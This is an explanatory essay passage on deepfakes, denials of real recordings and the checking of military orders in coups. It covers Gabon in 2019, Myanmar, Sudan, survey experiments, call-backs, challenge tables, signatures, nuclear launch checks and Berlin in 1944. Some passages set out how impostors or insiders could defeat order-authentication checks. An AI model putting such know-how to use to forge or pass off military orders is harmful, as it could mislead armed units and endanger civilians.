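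False reports also portray military governments as victims, sometimes to those governments' benefit. After Burkina Faso's junta said in April 2025 that it had foiled a coup, a Facebook video claimed to show crowds in the capital, Ouagadougou, rallying to its leader, Ibrahim Traoré. DUBAWA found that the crowd was attending a funeral in Cameroon in 2014. The taxis in the video were yellow, whereas Ouagadougou's are green. In June a video showed a supposed military aide saying that plotters had offered her €500,000 to kill Traoré. One detection tool gave a 98% probability that it was a deepfake. Both stories would discourage an officer who was thinking of moving against Traoré, the first by suggesting that the public would resist and the second by suggesting that fellow plotters might talk.

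After officers took power in Guinea-Bissau in November 2025, a TikTok account calling itself "BISSAU ELITE TV" announced that they had appointed a transitional president for three years, but the actual term was one year. National television had shown the swearing-in of General Horta Inta-A on 27 November, so the most reliable correction of the false report came from a broadcaster that the coup's leaders now controlled.

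## Genuine statements dismissed as fakes

A leader's rebuttal works only if people believe it. Zelensky answered the fake surrender video of March 2022 with a real one, which Ukrainians believed. If soldiers had dismissed both videos as fakes, he would have lost his quickest way of reaching them. Colonel Soulier accepted Malet's forged papers. A soldier who rejects a genuine message from a legitimate leader makes the opposite mistake, but may also end up on the wrong side.

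In 2019 the law professors Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by knowingly denying a real recording. Viewers can also honestly mistake a real recording for a forgery, because they notice a stiff face or an odd voice and remember that the broadcaster has misled them before. Some South Koreans reportedly thought their president's announcement of martial law in December 2024 was fake. Better evidence may persuade honest doubters, but a liar already knows that the recording is real. Lies and honest doubt often occur together because a liar needs an audience with some reason to doubt.

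### President Bongo's New Year address

The best-known case comes from Gabon, an oil-producing country in central Africa that one family had ruled since 1967. In October 2018, President Ali Bongo had a stroke while visiting Saudi Arabia. The government released a few pictures and a silent video, but the vice president did not admit the stroke until 9 December. On 31 December, Bongo gave the traditional New Year address from Gabon's embassy in Morocco, where he was recovering.

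The address was meant to calm people down, but many Gabonese thought Bongo looked wrong. According to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019), critics counted about 13 blinks in two minutes, less than half the usual rate, and noticed that his speech differed from earlier recordings. Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had run against Bongo twice, said the eyes moved out of time with the jaw and called the video a deepfake. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, told the magazine, "Something doesn't look right," but would not give a firm verdict. Deeptrace, a company that detects fake video, thought the recording was genuine but was not certain either.

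Moubamba had an obvious interest in the matter, but others had good reasons to be suspicious. Under the constitution, if a president became unfit to rule, the head of the Senate would take over and hold an election within 60 days. Bongo's party might not have had a successor ready, so it had a motive to hide how ill he was. The truth was also hard to learn elsewhere. Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* describes how the authorities censored news sites that questioned the official account. In 2019 they withdrew the accreditation of a French radio correspondent who had reported on Bongo's condition at a parade.

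The stiff face and changed voice were poor evidence of a fake, though, because a stroke can cause both. A government able to forge an address would presumably have made the president look livelier. Marc Ona Essangui, an activist who thought the government was concealing Bongo's condition, still believed that he was the man in the video.

Deeptrace returned to the case in September 2019 in *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), which reported that later forensic analysis had found no signs of manipulation but did not say who had carried it out. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes Bongo's appearance to makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery. A clean forensic result can't prove that a video is genuine, since a good forgery might pass the same tests. Bongo's later public appearances are stronger evidence, because they showed that he was alive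 and that the government did not need a double.

### What the soldiers said on 7 January

A week after the address, soldiers of the Republican Guard, the unit that protected the president, seized the national radio station. Many summaries link the seizure directly to the deepfake rumour. Gizmodo's headline was *‘Deepfake’ Claims Helped Lead to a Coup in Gabon*, and MIT Technology Review concluded that the mere idea of deepfakes had been enough to make a precarious situation unravel faster.

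The soldiers' statement doesn't support this. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, read it out, and Financial Afrik (2019) published it in full. He said that Bongo's address was meant to end the debate about his health but had strengthened doubts about whether he could do the job. He accused people clinging to power of displaying a sick man who had lost several of his physical and mental faculties. He called the address a "distressing spectacle" (translated by Euronews, 2019).

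When Obiang spoke of "manipulation" and theatrics, he meant that the president's circle was exploiting an ill man by sitting him in front of a camera. He never said that anyone had altered the video or that the man in it was somebody else. His argument depended on the video being real, since it was his main evidence that Bongo was unfit to govern.

Obiang may have had private doubts that he did not broadcast, and the rumour may have added to a general sense that the government was lying, but nobody has traced any soldier's decision to it. The statement also contained an older grievance, the killing of young people on the night of 31 August 2016, after that year's disputed election. At his trial in 2021 Obiang reportedly gave a different explanation, which also did not involve a deepfake. L'Union (2021), a Gabonese newspaper relying on a prisoners' rights group, reported that he told the court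 he had seen movements of weapons and mercenaries after the stroke and suspected insiders of planning to take power. His lawyer said the soldiers had complete confidence in Bongo and were there to protect him. That is hard to reconcile with the broadcast, and a defendant facing a long sentence had every reason to claim it.

The attempt failed within hours, and the broadcast shows why. Obiang denounced the senior officers as accomplices and asked ordinary soldiers to arm themselves and take over barracks and airports. He invited one general and one colonel, by name, to come to the National Assembly, which showed listeners that he still hoped for their support. A hesitating officer would have concluded that the army's leaders opposed the coup. Security forces stormed the station that morning and later found Obiang under a bed in a nearby house. Two suspects died. A special military court sentenced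 Obiang and two other soldiers to 15 years in prison and acquitted six co-defendants, according to Daily Monitor's *Three soldiers behind Gabon's failed 2019 coup jailed for 15 years*.

The address probably did help cause the attempt, but by truthfully showing that the president was weak. Everyone in Gabon could see this and knew that everyone else had seen it too. A president who looks ill has this problem even where the press is free. EBU's *Trump video glitch triggers deepfake claims and health concerns* reported that a glitch in a video of Donald Trump set off both deepfake claims and speculation about his health in September 2025.

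### A confession in Myanmar

On 23 March 2021, seven weeks after Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government, army television showed Phyo Min Thein, the detained former chief minister of Yangon. He said he had given cash and gold to Aung San Suu Kyi, the deposed leader. His face barely moved, his voice did not sound like his own and his lips seemed out of sync with the words. Many viewers decided the video was a deepfake, and screenshots spread showing that an online detector had labelled it fake with more than 90% confidence.

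Sam Gregory of Witness consulted deepfake makers and forensic specialists together with Henry Ajder, who had led the Deeptrace report. Most of them doubted that the video was fake, though they weren't sure. The copy people had tested was so compressed that lip glitches proved little and detectors were unreliable. The man's throat and chest moved in time with his speech. Gregory thought it more likely that a prisoner was reading a forced confession from a script. Phyo Min Thein later repeated the allegation in court, and in 2022 a court under the junta convicted Suu Kyi of taking the money.

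The viewers had good reason to distrust the army but picked the wrong explanation. A forced statement is worthless as evidence even if the recording of it is authentic. Calling the video a deepfake also gave the junta an easy answer, because it could have proved the footage was real without explaining how it had obtained the confession.

### Two recordings from Sudan's war

Sudan has been in a contested transfer of power since April 2023, when war broke out between the army under General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group led by Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025) compares reactions on X to a fake recording and to a real recording that its subject called fake. Mohamed took the most-liked comments under a post about each recording, labeled each comment as trusting or distrusting the post,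 and noted the reasons people gave.

The real recording was a leaked conversation in which the politician Mubarak Ardol and two others expressed embarrassing views about the revolution of 2018 and well-known political leaders. In July 2023 Ardol posted a statement saying that opponents had used AI to make the recording from publicly available samples of the speakers' voices. This was a clear attempt to exploit the liar's dividend, and it failed. Of 105 comments, 96 (91.4%) expressed distrust of his claim and two (1.9%) expressed belief in it.

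Of the reasons Mohamed coded, the most common (35.2%) was disbelief that AI could have produced the recording. Commenters pointed to voices talking over each other, a satnav in the background, inside jokes and local slang. Some thought they knew the man. One told Ardol that nobody would bother to fake the voice of a person with no influence.

In March 2024, the news presenter Jonny Gould posted a recording that he said was of Burhan ordering soldiers to attack civilians and occupy their homes. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, found that it was AI-generated. Of 106 comments, 82.1% expressed distrust of the post and 9.4% expressed trust. On the face of it, Sudanese users had recognised the order as fake.

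Only 10.3% of the reasons concerned AI or other fabrication. The largest group, 37%, attacked Gould as biased or ignorant of Sudan, and another 15.1% expressed support for the army. A further 16.4% came from people who accepted the recording, or at least did not dispute it, but objected to what Gould had written about it. One argued that the buildings Burhan mentioned stood near military sites, so the army might as well use them.

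These are percentages of reasons, and a comment could have up to three. The figures fit about 146 reasons across 87 distrusting comments. If so, about 24 of those 87 people did not object to the fake voice. Together with the ten who trusted the post, roughly a third of the commenters did not challenge the forgery. An army supporter who defends a shocking order given in a general's faked voice has already accepted that the general gave it.

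Mohamed lists serious limits. Nobody asked the commenters whether they believed the recording, so the labels are a researcher's interpretation, and "distrust" covers the whole post as well as the audio. People who comment may be more political than those who only read, and the platform decides who sees each post. Mohamed also excluded comments with profanity, which in a civil war may have removed some of the angriest opinions. Because the two posts had different authors and subjects, the gap between 82.1% and 91.4% can't show that people recognise real recordings better than fakes. The study still suggests that listeners judged both recordings largely by who was speaking and whose side they were on.

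### A commander whom people thought dead

The strongest Sudanese case of real footage being dismissed concerns Hemedti. Early in the war, army supporters spread a rumor that he was dead, and well-known politicians endorsed it. When videos of him appeared, people explained them as AI, a twin or even a humanoid robot. Detection tools did not support the claim that the footage was fake. In a Beam Reports survey cited by Mohamed, 378 respondents had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing the rumor. Of these, 52.6% thought it was real, and the other 47.4% distrusted it or weren't sure.

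Some of the people who started the story must have been lying, but many of those who believed it were probably sincere. A third of the 557 people in the wider survey said they had felt happy at the news. Mohamed calls this motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. It differs from the liar's dividend and falls short of honest doubt. People could also draw on earlier fakes. A TikTok account had posted cloned recordings of the former president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2023. In 2024 national television helped promote an AI-made conversation between Hemedti and civilian politicians that had already been exposed as fake.

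The army might have gained a great deal if RSF fighters had believed the rumour that Hemedti was dead, since a dead commander can't reward loyalty or punish desertion. But the RSF kept fighting in his name. His officers could hear from him through their chain of command, while the survey measured the opinions of the public, who had no such channel.

### Does crying fake work?

Ardol may have failed only because he was unpopular. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the tactic with 15,287 American adults in five survey experiments between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each main party, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. Some then read an invented response in which the politician claimed that the story was false or the video was a deepfake. One version stressed that nobody can tell what is true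 any more, and the other blamed political opponents.

Two of the experiments compared written reports of the scandal with video of it. The table shows how much support the politician gained compared with staying silent, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). A gain of 0.2 counts as medium-sized in this field.

| Survey | Evidence | "Nobody can tell what is true" | "My opponents did this" |
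|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021, 2,503 people | Text | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| February 2021, 2,503 people | Video | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| November 2022, 4,432 people | Text | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| November 2022, 4,432 people | Video | No significant gain | 0.14 |

Calling a true story false worked well against written reports. In the first experiment, 44% of people opposed a politician who stayed silent, while 32 to 34% opposed one who called the story false. Opposition fell even among supporters of the other party. The tactic mostly failed against video, except just after the 2022 midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high and more people had heard of deepfakes. The researchers could not tell which of these explained the different result.

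Two further results suggest that deepfakes matter less here. Calling a written story misinformation gained slightly more support than simply denying it, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In one experiment, a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim eliminated the gain, which had been only 0.08. The benefit credited to deepfakes may come largely from denial itself, which served liars well enough before AI.

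A later experiment did find that politicians could benefit from dismissing real video as fake. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people, mostly German students, real footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words in a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they claimed the video was a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised.

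The two findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno compared claiming that a video was a deepfake with staying silent, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared it with apologising for being drunk at work, which would damage anyone. Grohmann's team also measured how far people thought the video was manipulated. That belief accounted for only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point gap between liars and apologisers. Most of the liars' advantage therefore came from something else, probably from not having confessed.

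The ratings of the genuine footage are more striking for the case of Gabon. Participants rated one politician's video 4.09 on a scale where 4 meant "undecided" and 7 meant manipulated, even though he had apologised and accepted that it was real. By early 2024, slurred speech and long pauses were enough to make this group unsure about a real video.

None of these experiments involved soldiers or a struggle for power. An officer deciding whether to obey a president cares more about whether the president is still in charge than whether he is competent, so the numbers can't be carried over. But the experiments suggest that a government could deny a real defection most successfully if officers read the news as text, like Colonel Mongao's post in the Philippines, and least successfully if they could watch the defecting general speak.

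### When doubt costs a government more than deception

Many commentators hold that the doubt deepfakes create is more dangerous than the deepfakes themselves, and there is a sound argument for this. Most videos of a president on official channels are genuine. If two in a hundred are fake, someone who accepts them all makes two mistakes, while someone who rejects them all makes 98. In that case, doubt does more harm overall unless one deception does as much harm as 49 wrongful dismissals.

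Soldiers often risk less by dismissing a genuine statement than by believing a fake one. A unit that obeys a false order to surrender may be lost for good, while one that ignores a real speech by the president will usually receive the same instructions from its own headquarters an hour later. Scepticism about public videos therefore does an army little harm as long as its chain of command works. It can also protect a sitting government by making real defections less persuasive, as in the earlier worked example.

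The balance changes when the leader is missing and people dispute whether he is alive or still able to govern. There may then be no headquarters that can settle the question, so people have to rely mainly on a recording. In July 1944, news that Hitler had survived brought wavering officers back to the regime within hours. If they could have dismissed it as a forgery, the plotters would have had more time. Bongo was in a similar position in Morocco, as was Hemedti at the start of Sudan's war, at least as far as the public could tell.

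So far there is little evidence for the general claim. No one has documented a unit refusing a genuine order because it thought the order was a deepfake, and in Gabon, the usual example, the mutineers treated the video as real. The experiments also did not show that a single false claim that something is fake lowers people's trust in the media compared with saying nothing. Repeated false claims over years might, but these studies were too short to test that.

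A live appearance by Bongo would have disproved the deepfake theory in Gabon, but it would also have shown the country the illness that Obiang was complaining about. *Gabon : anatomie d'un coup d'État* (Gaulme 2023) attributes the 2019 coup attempt to the president's failing health. The Republican Guard removed Bongo in August 2023, just after the announcement that he had won another disputed election.

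## How armed forces check that an order is genuine

People who doubted Ali Bongo's New Year address could examine little besides the recording. An officer who doubts an order can usually do more, because armies have long faced false messages and have developed several ways to check them. These methods mostly test the message rather than the sender's right to command, so the officer may still obey the wrong people.

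### Four questions about one order

Suppose a battalion is holding a bridge outside the capital during a coup attempt and receives a message from division headquarters ordering it to leave. The battalion commander can ask who sent the message, whether anyone altered it on the way, whether it is current, and whether the sender has the authority to give the order.

Authentication means checking that a message comes from its stated sender and that nobody has altered it. An authenticated message can still be out of date. An enemy could record a real order to withdraw on Monday and send it again on Thursday, and it would pass both checks.

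Lawful authority is the legal right to give an order, and an authentic, recent order can lack it. If the general commanding a division has joined a coup and orders a battalion to move, the battalion should stay where it is, even if the order is authentic and only an hour old.

### Recognising a voice

The quickest check is to hear the order from someone familiar. An officer who has worked under a general for two years knows the general's voice and turns of phrase, and a live conversation also shows that the order is current. Hitler relied on this kind of direct contact in July 1944, when Major Otto Ernst Remer's battalion was sealing off Berlin's government quarter for the plotters. He won Remer back by speaking to him on the telephone.

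Voice cloning removes most of the value of recognizing a commander's voice on the telephone. Suppose, as an invented example, that impostors make 500 of every 10,000 unusual telephone orders, or one in 20, and that a real commander always sounds right. If only one impostor in 100 can imitate the voice, listeners accept five false calls along with 9,500 genuine ones, so about one accepted call in 1,900 is false. If cloning lets 80 in 100 impostors sound right, listeners accept 400 false calls, and about one accepted call in 25 is false. Listening for the voice then reduces the risk only from one in 20 to one in 25. Any clone good enough to fool most listeners has much the same effect.

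A battalion commander who receives a live call from someone claiming to be a general can ask about something only the two of them should know, such as what the general said at last month's exercise. A voice clone does not give the caller that knowledge, although a former aide working for the plotters might. The commander cannot question a recorded message, such as the voicemails left by whoever imitated Marco Rubio in 2025.

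Software that looks for signs of forgery is a poor substitute for confirming an order through the chain of command or another separate source. Gazis and colleagues recommend that military users combine such software with records of where a file came from and verification by the chain of command, because mistaking a fake for a genuine file, or the reverse, could affect operations. Byman and colleagues expect detection to become infeasible, or too slow to be useful, because forgers can train their systems against each new detector. They suggest confirming orders given during an operation through a separate source, such as a verification code.

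### Calling back and asking for it in writing

The simplest way to check an order with a separate source is to call headquarters back. The recipient hangs up, looks up the number in the unit's own directory and rings it. A forger can make a false number appear on the recipient's screen but cannot easily control where a call to the real headquarters goes. The directory must predate the order, since a forger could supply a false number. The FBI gave civilians similar advice in May 2025, when it warned about callers using AI voices to impersonate senior American officials.

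Calling back to confirm an order answers more of the four questions than most methods do. Reading the order back exposes any alteration, and a duty officer may know that the general named in it lost his post that morning. But the check is only as reliable as the person who answers the phone. Suppose a cloned voice fools the battalion commander 80% of the time and a forger can divert the return call 1% of the time. If the two are independent, both succeed in 0.8% of attempts. The rate could be higher if the forger has an accomplice in the duty room.

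Armies also confirm spoken orders in writing. A formal military message normally carries a serial number, a list of addressees, and the date and time in a fixed format, in which 051430Z DEC 26 means 2:30 p.m. Greenwich time on 5 December 2026. A clerk who logs the serial numbers will notice if one is repeated or missing. A battalion commander can also ask another addressee whether they received the same order.

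Malet's orders were in writing too, so a written order proves little by itself about who sent it. Requiring written orders helps against a real but disloyal superior mainly by creating a record. A general who would tell a battalion by telephone to leave a bridge may hesitate to sign an order that a court could later read.

### Challenge and reply

Radio operators often have to identify stations run by people they have never met. American field manuals on tactical radio describe a method called challenge and reply, in which every station on a network uses the same printed table of random letters for a limited period. One operator says two letters, for example "Kilo Romeo". The other finds row K, looks for R in that row and reads out the letter next to it, which an impostor without the table would have to guess.

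An impostor has a 1 in 26 chance (3.8%) of guessing a random one-letter reply and a 1 in 676 chance (0.15%) of guessing a two-letter reply, because there are 26 possibilities for each letter. Asking for a second one-letter reply has the same effect as asking for two letters at once.

An impostor who guesses a one-letter reply has one chance in 26 of being right. An impostor who calls 26 stations and gets a fresh challenge from each has a 64% chance of fooling at least one. With two-letter replies, that chance falls to just under 4%. Operators therefore need to report a wrong answer immediately to warn other stations.

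An impostor can answer a challenge without guessing by passing it to a third station and repeating the correct answer its operator gives, so operators treat a slow reply as suspicious and challenge again. Impostors can also learn answers by listening. A table with 26 rows of 26 letters has 676 possible challenges, and each overheard exchange reveals the answer to one. After 50 exchanges, an impostor knows about 7% of the answers, which is one reason the tables expire quickly. Impostors could also collect answers by posing as the challenger, so a careful operator who answers a challenge then issues one in return.

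A unit that must keep radio silence can't transmit a challenge to the sender. Instead, the sender can read out a code that the unit already holds and will accept only once or only at a certain time. The manuals call this transmission authentication.

A correct reply to a challenge shows that someone at the other end has the code table for the current period. It does not identify the speaker or authenticate the order that follows. Plotters who have captured a headquarters with its code tables intact can answer every challenge correctly.

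### Codes and signatures that cover the words

A message authentication code is a short tag calculated from the text of a message and a secret key that the sender and recipient share. The sender transmits the tag with the message, and the recipient repeats the calculation and compares the results. If anyone without the key has changed a word, the tags will almost certainly not match. A forger guessing at random would get a 32-bit tag right about once in 4.3 billion tries. Many encrypted radio and data links do these calculations automatically.

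The weakness of a shared key is that everyone who holds it can make a valid authentication tag. If a division shares one key with ten battalions, any of the ten can send the others an order that appears to come from division. Nobody can later prove from the tag which battalion sent the order.

A digital signature uses two keys. The signer keeps a private key, and anyone may have the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them. The US Department of Defense issues its personnel a Common Access Card, an identity card with a chip that holds private keys and works with a PIN. The department also issues certificates, which are signed statements that a given public key belongs to a given officer.

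Signing starts with a digest, a number that a fixed formula computes from the whole text. This example uses RSA, a real signature method, with numbers small enough to check on a calculator. The digest here is the remainder when the sum of the letters, numbered from A = 1 to Z = 26, is divided by 33. HOLD THE BRIDGE adds up to 117, so its digest is 18.

The general's public key is 33 and 3, and his private key is 7. To sign an order whose digest is 18, his card multiplies seven 18s together, which gives 612,220,032, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 6. The order goes out with 6 attached as its signature. To verify it, the battalion's computer multiplies three 6s together, which gives 216, and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 18. If this matches the digest the computer works out from the text it received, the signature is good.

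Now suppose that someone on the way changes HOLD to LEAVE.

| | Order as signed | Order with one word changed |
|---|---|---|
| Text received | HOLD THE BRIDGE | LEAVE THE BRIDGE |
| Total of the letters | 117 | 123 |
| Digest of the text | 18 | 24 |
| Signature attached | 6 | 6 |
| Number recovered from the signature | 18 | 18 |
| Result | They match | They differ, so the computer rejects the order |

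The forger needs a signature that turns into 24, and making one requires the private key. In this small example, anyone who notices that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the private key, 7. A real 3,072-bit RSA key uses a 925-digit number, and its security depends on nobody being able to find the two numbers that were multiplied to make it. The example's digest is also far too weak, since rearranging the letters gives the same total. With a real digest formula such as SHA-256, changing one word changes about half of the 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same result.

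A digital signature shows which card signed an order, but not whether the officer signed willingly or still held his post. It also does not show that the order is current unless the signed text includes a time or serial number. An army can revoke a dismissed officer's certificate, and computers that check the list of revoked certificates will then reject his signature. In a divided army, whoever controls that list can revoke loyal commanders' certificates and leave the plotters' certificates working, so that those computers accept the plotters' orders and reject the loyal commanders' orders.

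### Two people, and the checks on nuclear orders

Some actions are too dangerous to leave to one person, even one with a valid order, so a two-person rule requires two authorised people to carry them out together. The second person can refuse, which makes this one of the few methods that leave room to ask whether the order should be obeyed. If one officer in fifty would act on a bad order, two independent officers would both do so once in 2,500 times. But officers who sit in the same room and hear the same message are not independent, especially if one outranks the other.

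Nuclear forces combine most of these methods. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and he carries a card of codes to identify himself. The Pentagon's command centre challenges him and he replies from the card. The centre then sends a short coded message to the crews. In a missile launch centre, two officers compare it with sealed codes from a two-lock safe, then turn keys too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew in another centre must do the same. Locks on weapons or launch systems open only with a code from higher up, which prevents a crew from acting without an order.

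The steps for checking an American nuclear launch order give strong evidence that it came from the president, is intact and is current. They do not test the president's judgement. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and later discharged him. Officers must refuse a clearly illegal order, but the launch procedure gives a crew very little time to consider whether it has received one.

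During a contested transfer of power, the person entitled to use the launch codes can lose control of them. In the Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters cut Gorbachev's communications at his holiday house in Crimea, including the link to the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. The defence minister, who was one of the plotters, had a similar briefcase. Britain has a plan for when nobody can send an order. Each of its nuclear-armed submarines carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if the government has been destroyed. When a new prime minister takes office, officials destroy the old letters unread.

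Armies could not check every order this way, because a division sends its units hundreds of ordinary messages a day. The checks are practical for nuclear orders because the US president may never send one, and the crews who would receive one train constantly for it.

| Method | Who sent it? | Altered? | Current? | May the sender order it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar voice or face | Weak evidence since cloning | Only in a live talk | Only in a live talk | No |
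| Call-back | Yes, if the right person answers | Yes, if read back | Yes | Sometimes, if the duty officer knows |
| Written confirmation | Weak evidence | Yes, by comparing copies | Yes, from date and number | No, but it leaves a record |
| Challenge and reply | Someone with the table | No | Yes | No |
| Message authentication code | Someone with the shared key | Yes | Only with a time or number | No |
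| Digital signature | The holder of one card | Yes | Only with a time or number | No, unless someone has revoked the card |
| Two-person rule | No | No | No | Partly, since either person can refuse |

### Where the checks don't reach

These checks work only when orders travel through official channels, and many do not. Officers use personal phones and messaging apps because they are quick and everyone has them. An app such as Signal encrypts messages well and shows which account sent them, but an impostor can open an account in a general's name. Senior officials can be careless too. In March 2025 the US defence secretary and others discussed an imminent strike on Yemen in a Signal group to which one of them had added a journalist by mistake.

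A televised address is harder to verify. A soldier watching a president declare martial law cannot issue a challenge, and the broadcast carries no code to check. Some broadcasters and governments attach content credentials, a signed record of a file's origin, but these are meant for the public. The sensible rule for a unit is to treat an address as news and wait for orders from its own headquarters.

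That rule works only if the unit can reach headquarters. Plotters often try to cut telephone lines and jam radios in the first hour, and fighting or a power cut may also break communications. A unit that is cut off has only its standing orders and whatever it can see. If those orders are to do nothing without authentication, plotters can paralyse loyal units by cutting a cable. Byman and colleagues note that soldiers warned about fakes may also delay acting on real orders, or ignore them, at the worst moment.

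Some units never receive codes. Second-line formations like Soulier's cohort tend to get them last, as do reserve battalions and provincial police in many countries. Allies hold different codes or none, and foreign volunteers may report to officers they have met only on a screen, like the members of Ukraine's International Legion who took the fake Poroshenko call. An army has good reason not to give its best codes to a militia whose loyalty it doubts. As a result, the armed groups whose choice of side is least certain in a crisis often have the fewest ways to check what they hear.

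Authentication is weakest against insiders with valid keys. A chief of staff who joins a coup can sign orders with his own card and answer challenges from the current table, and units that call back to confirm reach his own staff. Albrecht and colleagues found that elite officers' coups succeed far more often than combat officers' coups, and access to genuine channels probably helps to explain why. Authentication makes it harder for an outsider like Malet to move troops, but it makes a disloyal insider's orders more convincing because they pass every check.

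### The cryptography news of December 2026

Digital signatures also depend on mathematical problems that somebody may one day solve. On 5 December 2026 two leading AI companies, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, announced that while testing unreleased models they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and are withholding their methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

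Three days earlier the US National Security Agency, or NSA (2026), had told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. It asked them to list everything that relies on older methods, including digital signatures. It singled out the signatures that devices use to check their own built-in software, because some equipment can't be updated and will need replacing. On the same day the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned.

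Nobody has publicly named the affected cryptographic methods. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that it is also not public whether the discoveries weaken them or break them completely. There is no public report of anyone using these findings to forge a signature on a military order or anything else.

Two engineers disagree about how much can be inferred from the NSA's guidance, which lists methods that operators should look for. The list includes the 256-bit elliptic curves, a family of short keys in wide use on the internet, but not RSA. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes from this that those curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, answers that the agency's earlier guidance already approved only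 the larger curves and long RSA keys, so the same list would have appeared with or without a new attack. Hurst's caution seems right. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, add that the guidance does not describe any of the listed methods as broken or weakened, and that none of them was approved for national security systems.

If Valsorda is right, the American networks that carry the most sensitive orders should already have been avoiding the weakened methods. Some may not have been, since the agency would have little reason to ask operators to search for methods that nobody was using. Other armed forces, police forces and developers of commercial messaging apps choose their own methods.

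Hurst explains that a practical attack on signatures would let an attacker impersonate a server or sign a software update without a quantum computer. If the attacker could forge certificates under an old master key, every computer that still trusted that key would be exposed, including those that had already added its replacement. The same would apply to a signed order, because the battalion's computer would check the forged signature against a forged certificate and report that the general had sent it.

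Encrypted messages need protection years ahead, because someone can record them today and read them once the encryption is broken. A forger, by contrast, has to break the signature method in time to use the false order. The signature on an order to leave a bridge matters mainly until the battalion has left, so breaking the method in 2030 would not help anyone forge an order in 2026. However, the identity cards, master keys and equipment may stay in use for decades.

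Replacing them will take years. According to Matishak and Martin, an executive order of June 2026 requires agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum signatures by 2031 and to finish the move by 2035. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that the NSA's call came a month before a 1 January deadline in its own programme for national security systems. In November the General Services Administration, a civilian agency, began running post-quantum encryption on its employees' identity cards. Johnson (2026), in *GSA says post-quantum work on PIV cards shows new encryption can work*, reports this as evidence that the new methods can run on old technology.

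The older checks may be less exposed. A printed code table depends on keeping the paper secret, not on a mathematical problem, and a call-back needs only a telephone and an honest person at the other end. Message authentication codes use shared secrets rather than public keys, but some systems distribute those secrets by public-key methods that may need replacing.

The news could also affect a crisis without any forgery. Johnson describes how the lack of detail led to increasingly dire speculation online, including fears that attackers had badly compromised RSA. A commander who had ignored a correctly signed order could now say he thought the signature was forged. As long as the agencies keep the affected methods secret, his headquarters might find it hard to prove him wrong.

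## Real channels used without lawful authority

Plotters who already work in a headquarters can use its teleprinters, codes and generals' names, so an unlawful order may come through the proper channel. Malet, by contrast, had to bring his own forged papers to the barracks in 1812. In Berlin in 1944 and in Turkey in 2016, officers sent orders over military networks without the legal right to give them. Spanish officers moved their own troops in 1981 and claimed that the king approved. In South Korea in 2024, the orders came from the sitting president, and courts were still ruling on them two years later.

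### Berlin, 20 July 1944

The German army had an emergency plan, Valkyrie, for using the Reserve Army (the troops stationed at home) if bombing or a revolt by foreign forced labourers caused order to break down. Hitler had approved it, and only he and the Reserve Army's commander, General Friedrich Fromm, could activate it. General Friedrich Olbricht, Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg and other officers secretly rewrote it as a plan for a coup in which ordinary units would arrest Nazi officials, believing they were putting down a coup by the party.

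At about 12:30 on 20 July Stauffenberg, Fromm's chief of staff, set off a bomb at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. He flew back to Berlin convinced that Hitler was dead, and the plotters announced it by telex to the regional commanders. German History in Documents and Images' *Telex Message by the Conspiratorial Stauffenberg Group* has the text in English. In the telex they blamed an "unscrupulous clique of party leaders" for trying to seize power, and claimed that the government had declared martial law and given supreme command to Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben. They believed that Hitler was dead but had made up the rest. Witzleben had held no command since 1942.

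Fromm refused to take part because he had telephoned East Prussia and learned that Hitler was alive. The plotters locked him up and sent orders in his name. According to Heinemann's *Das Ende des Staatsstreichs* (2020), even Hitler's staff thought for a long time that Fromm was behind the orders.

The genuine channel was slow. Most regional headquarters needed time to decode the messages, and the announcement of Hitler's death reached them along with radio reports that he had survived, so most commanders waited. The plotters had meant to send the alert before the bomb went off. They sent it early on 15 July, but Stauffenberg did not set off his bomb that day, and they barely managed to pass the alert off as an exercise, so they could not risk sending it early again. On the evening of 20 July, Lieutenant Wolfram Röhrig, who ran the message centre, also began holding back their messages.

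### Major Remer's telephone call

The most important unit in Berlin was the Guard Battalion under Major Otto Ernst Remer, a committed Nazi. The alert reached it at ten past four. General Paul von Hase, the city commandant and one of the plotters, told Remer that Hitler had met with an accident and that the army had taken over executive power. He ordered Remer to seal off the government quarter and let nobody through, not even generals or ministers.

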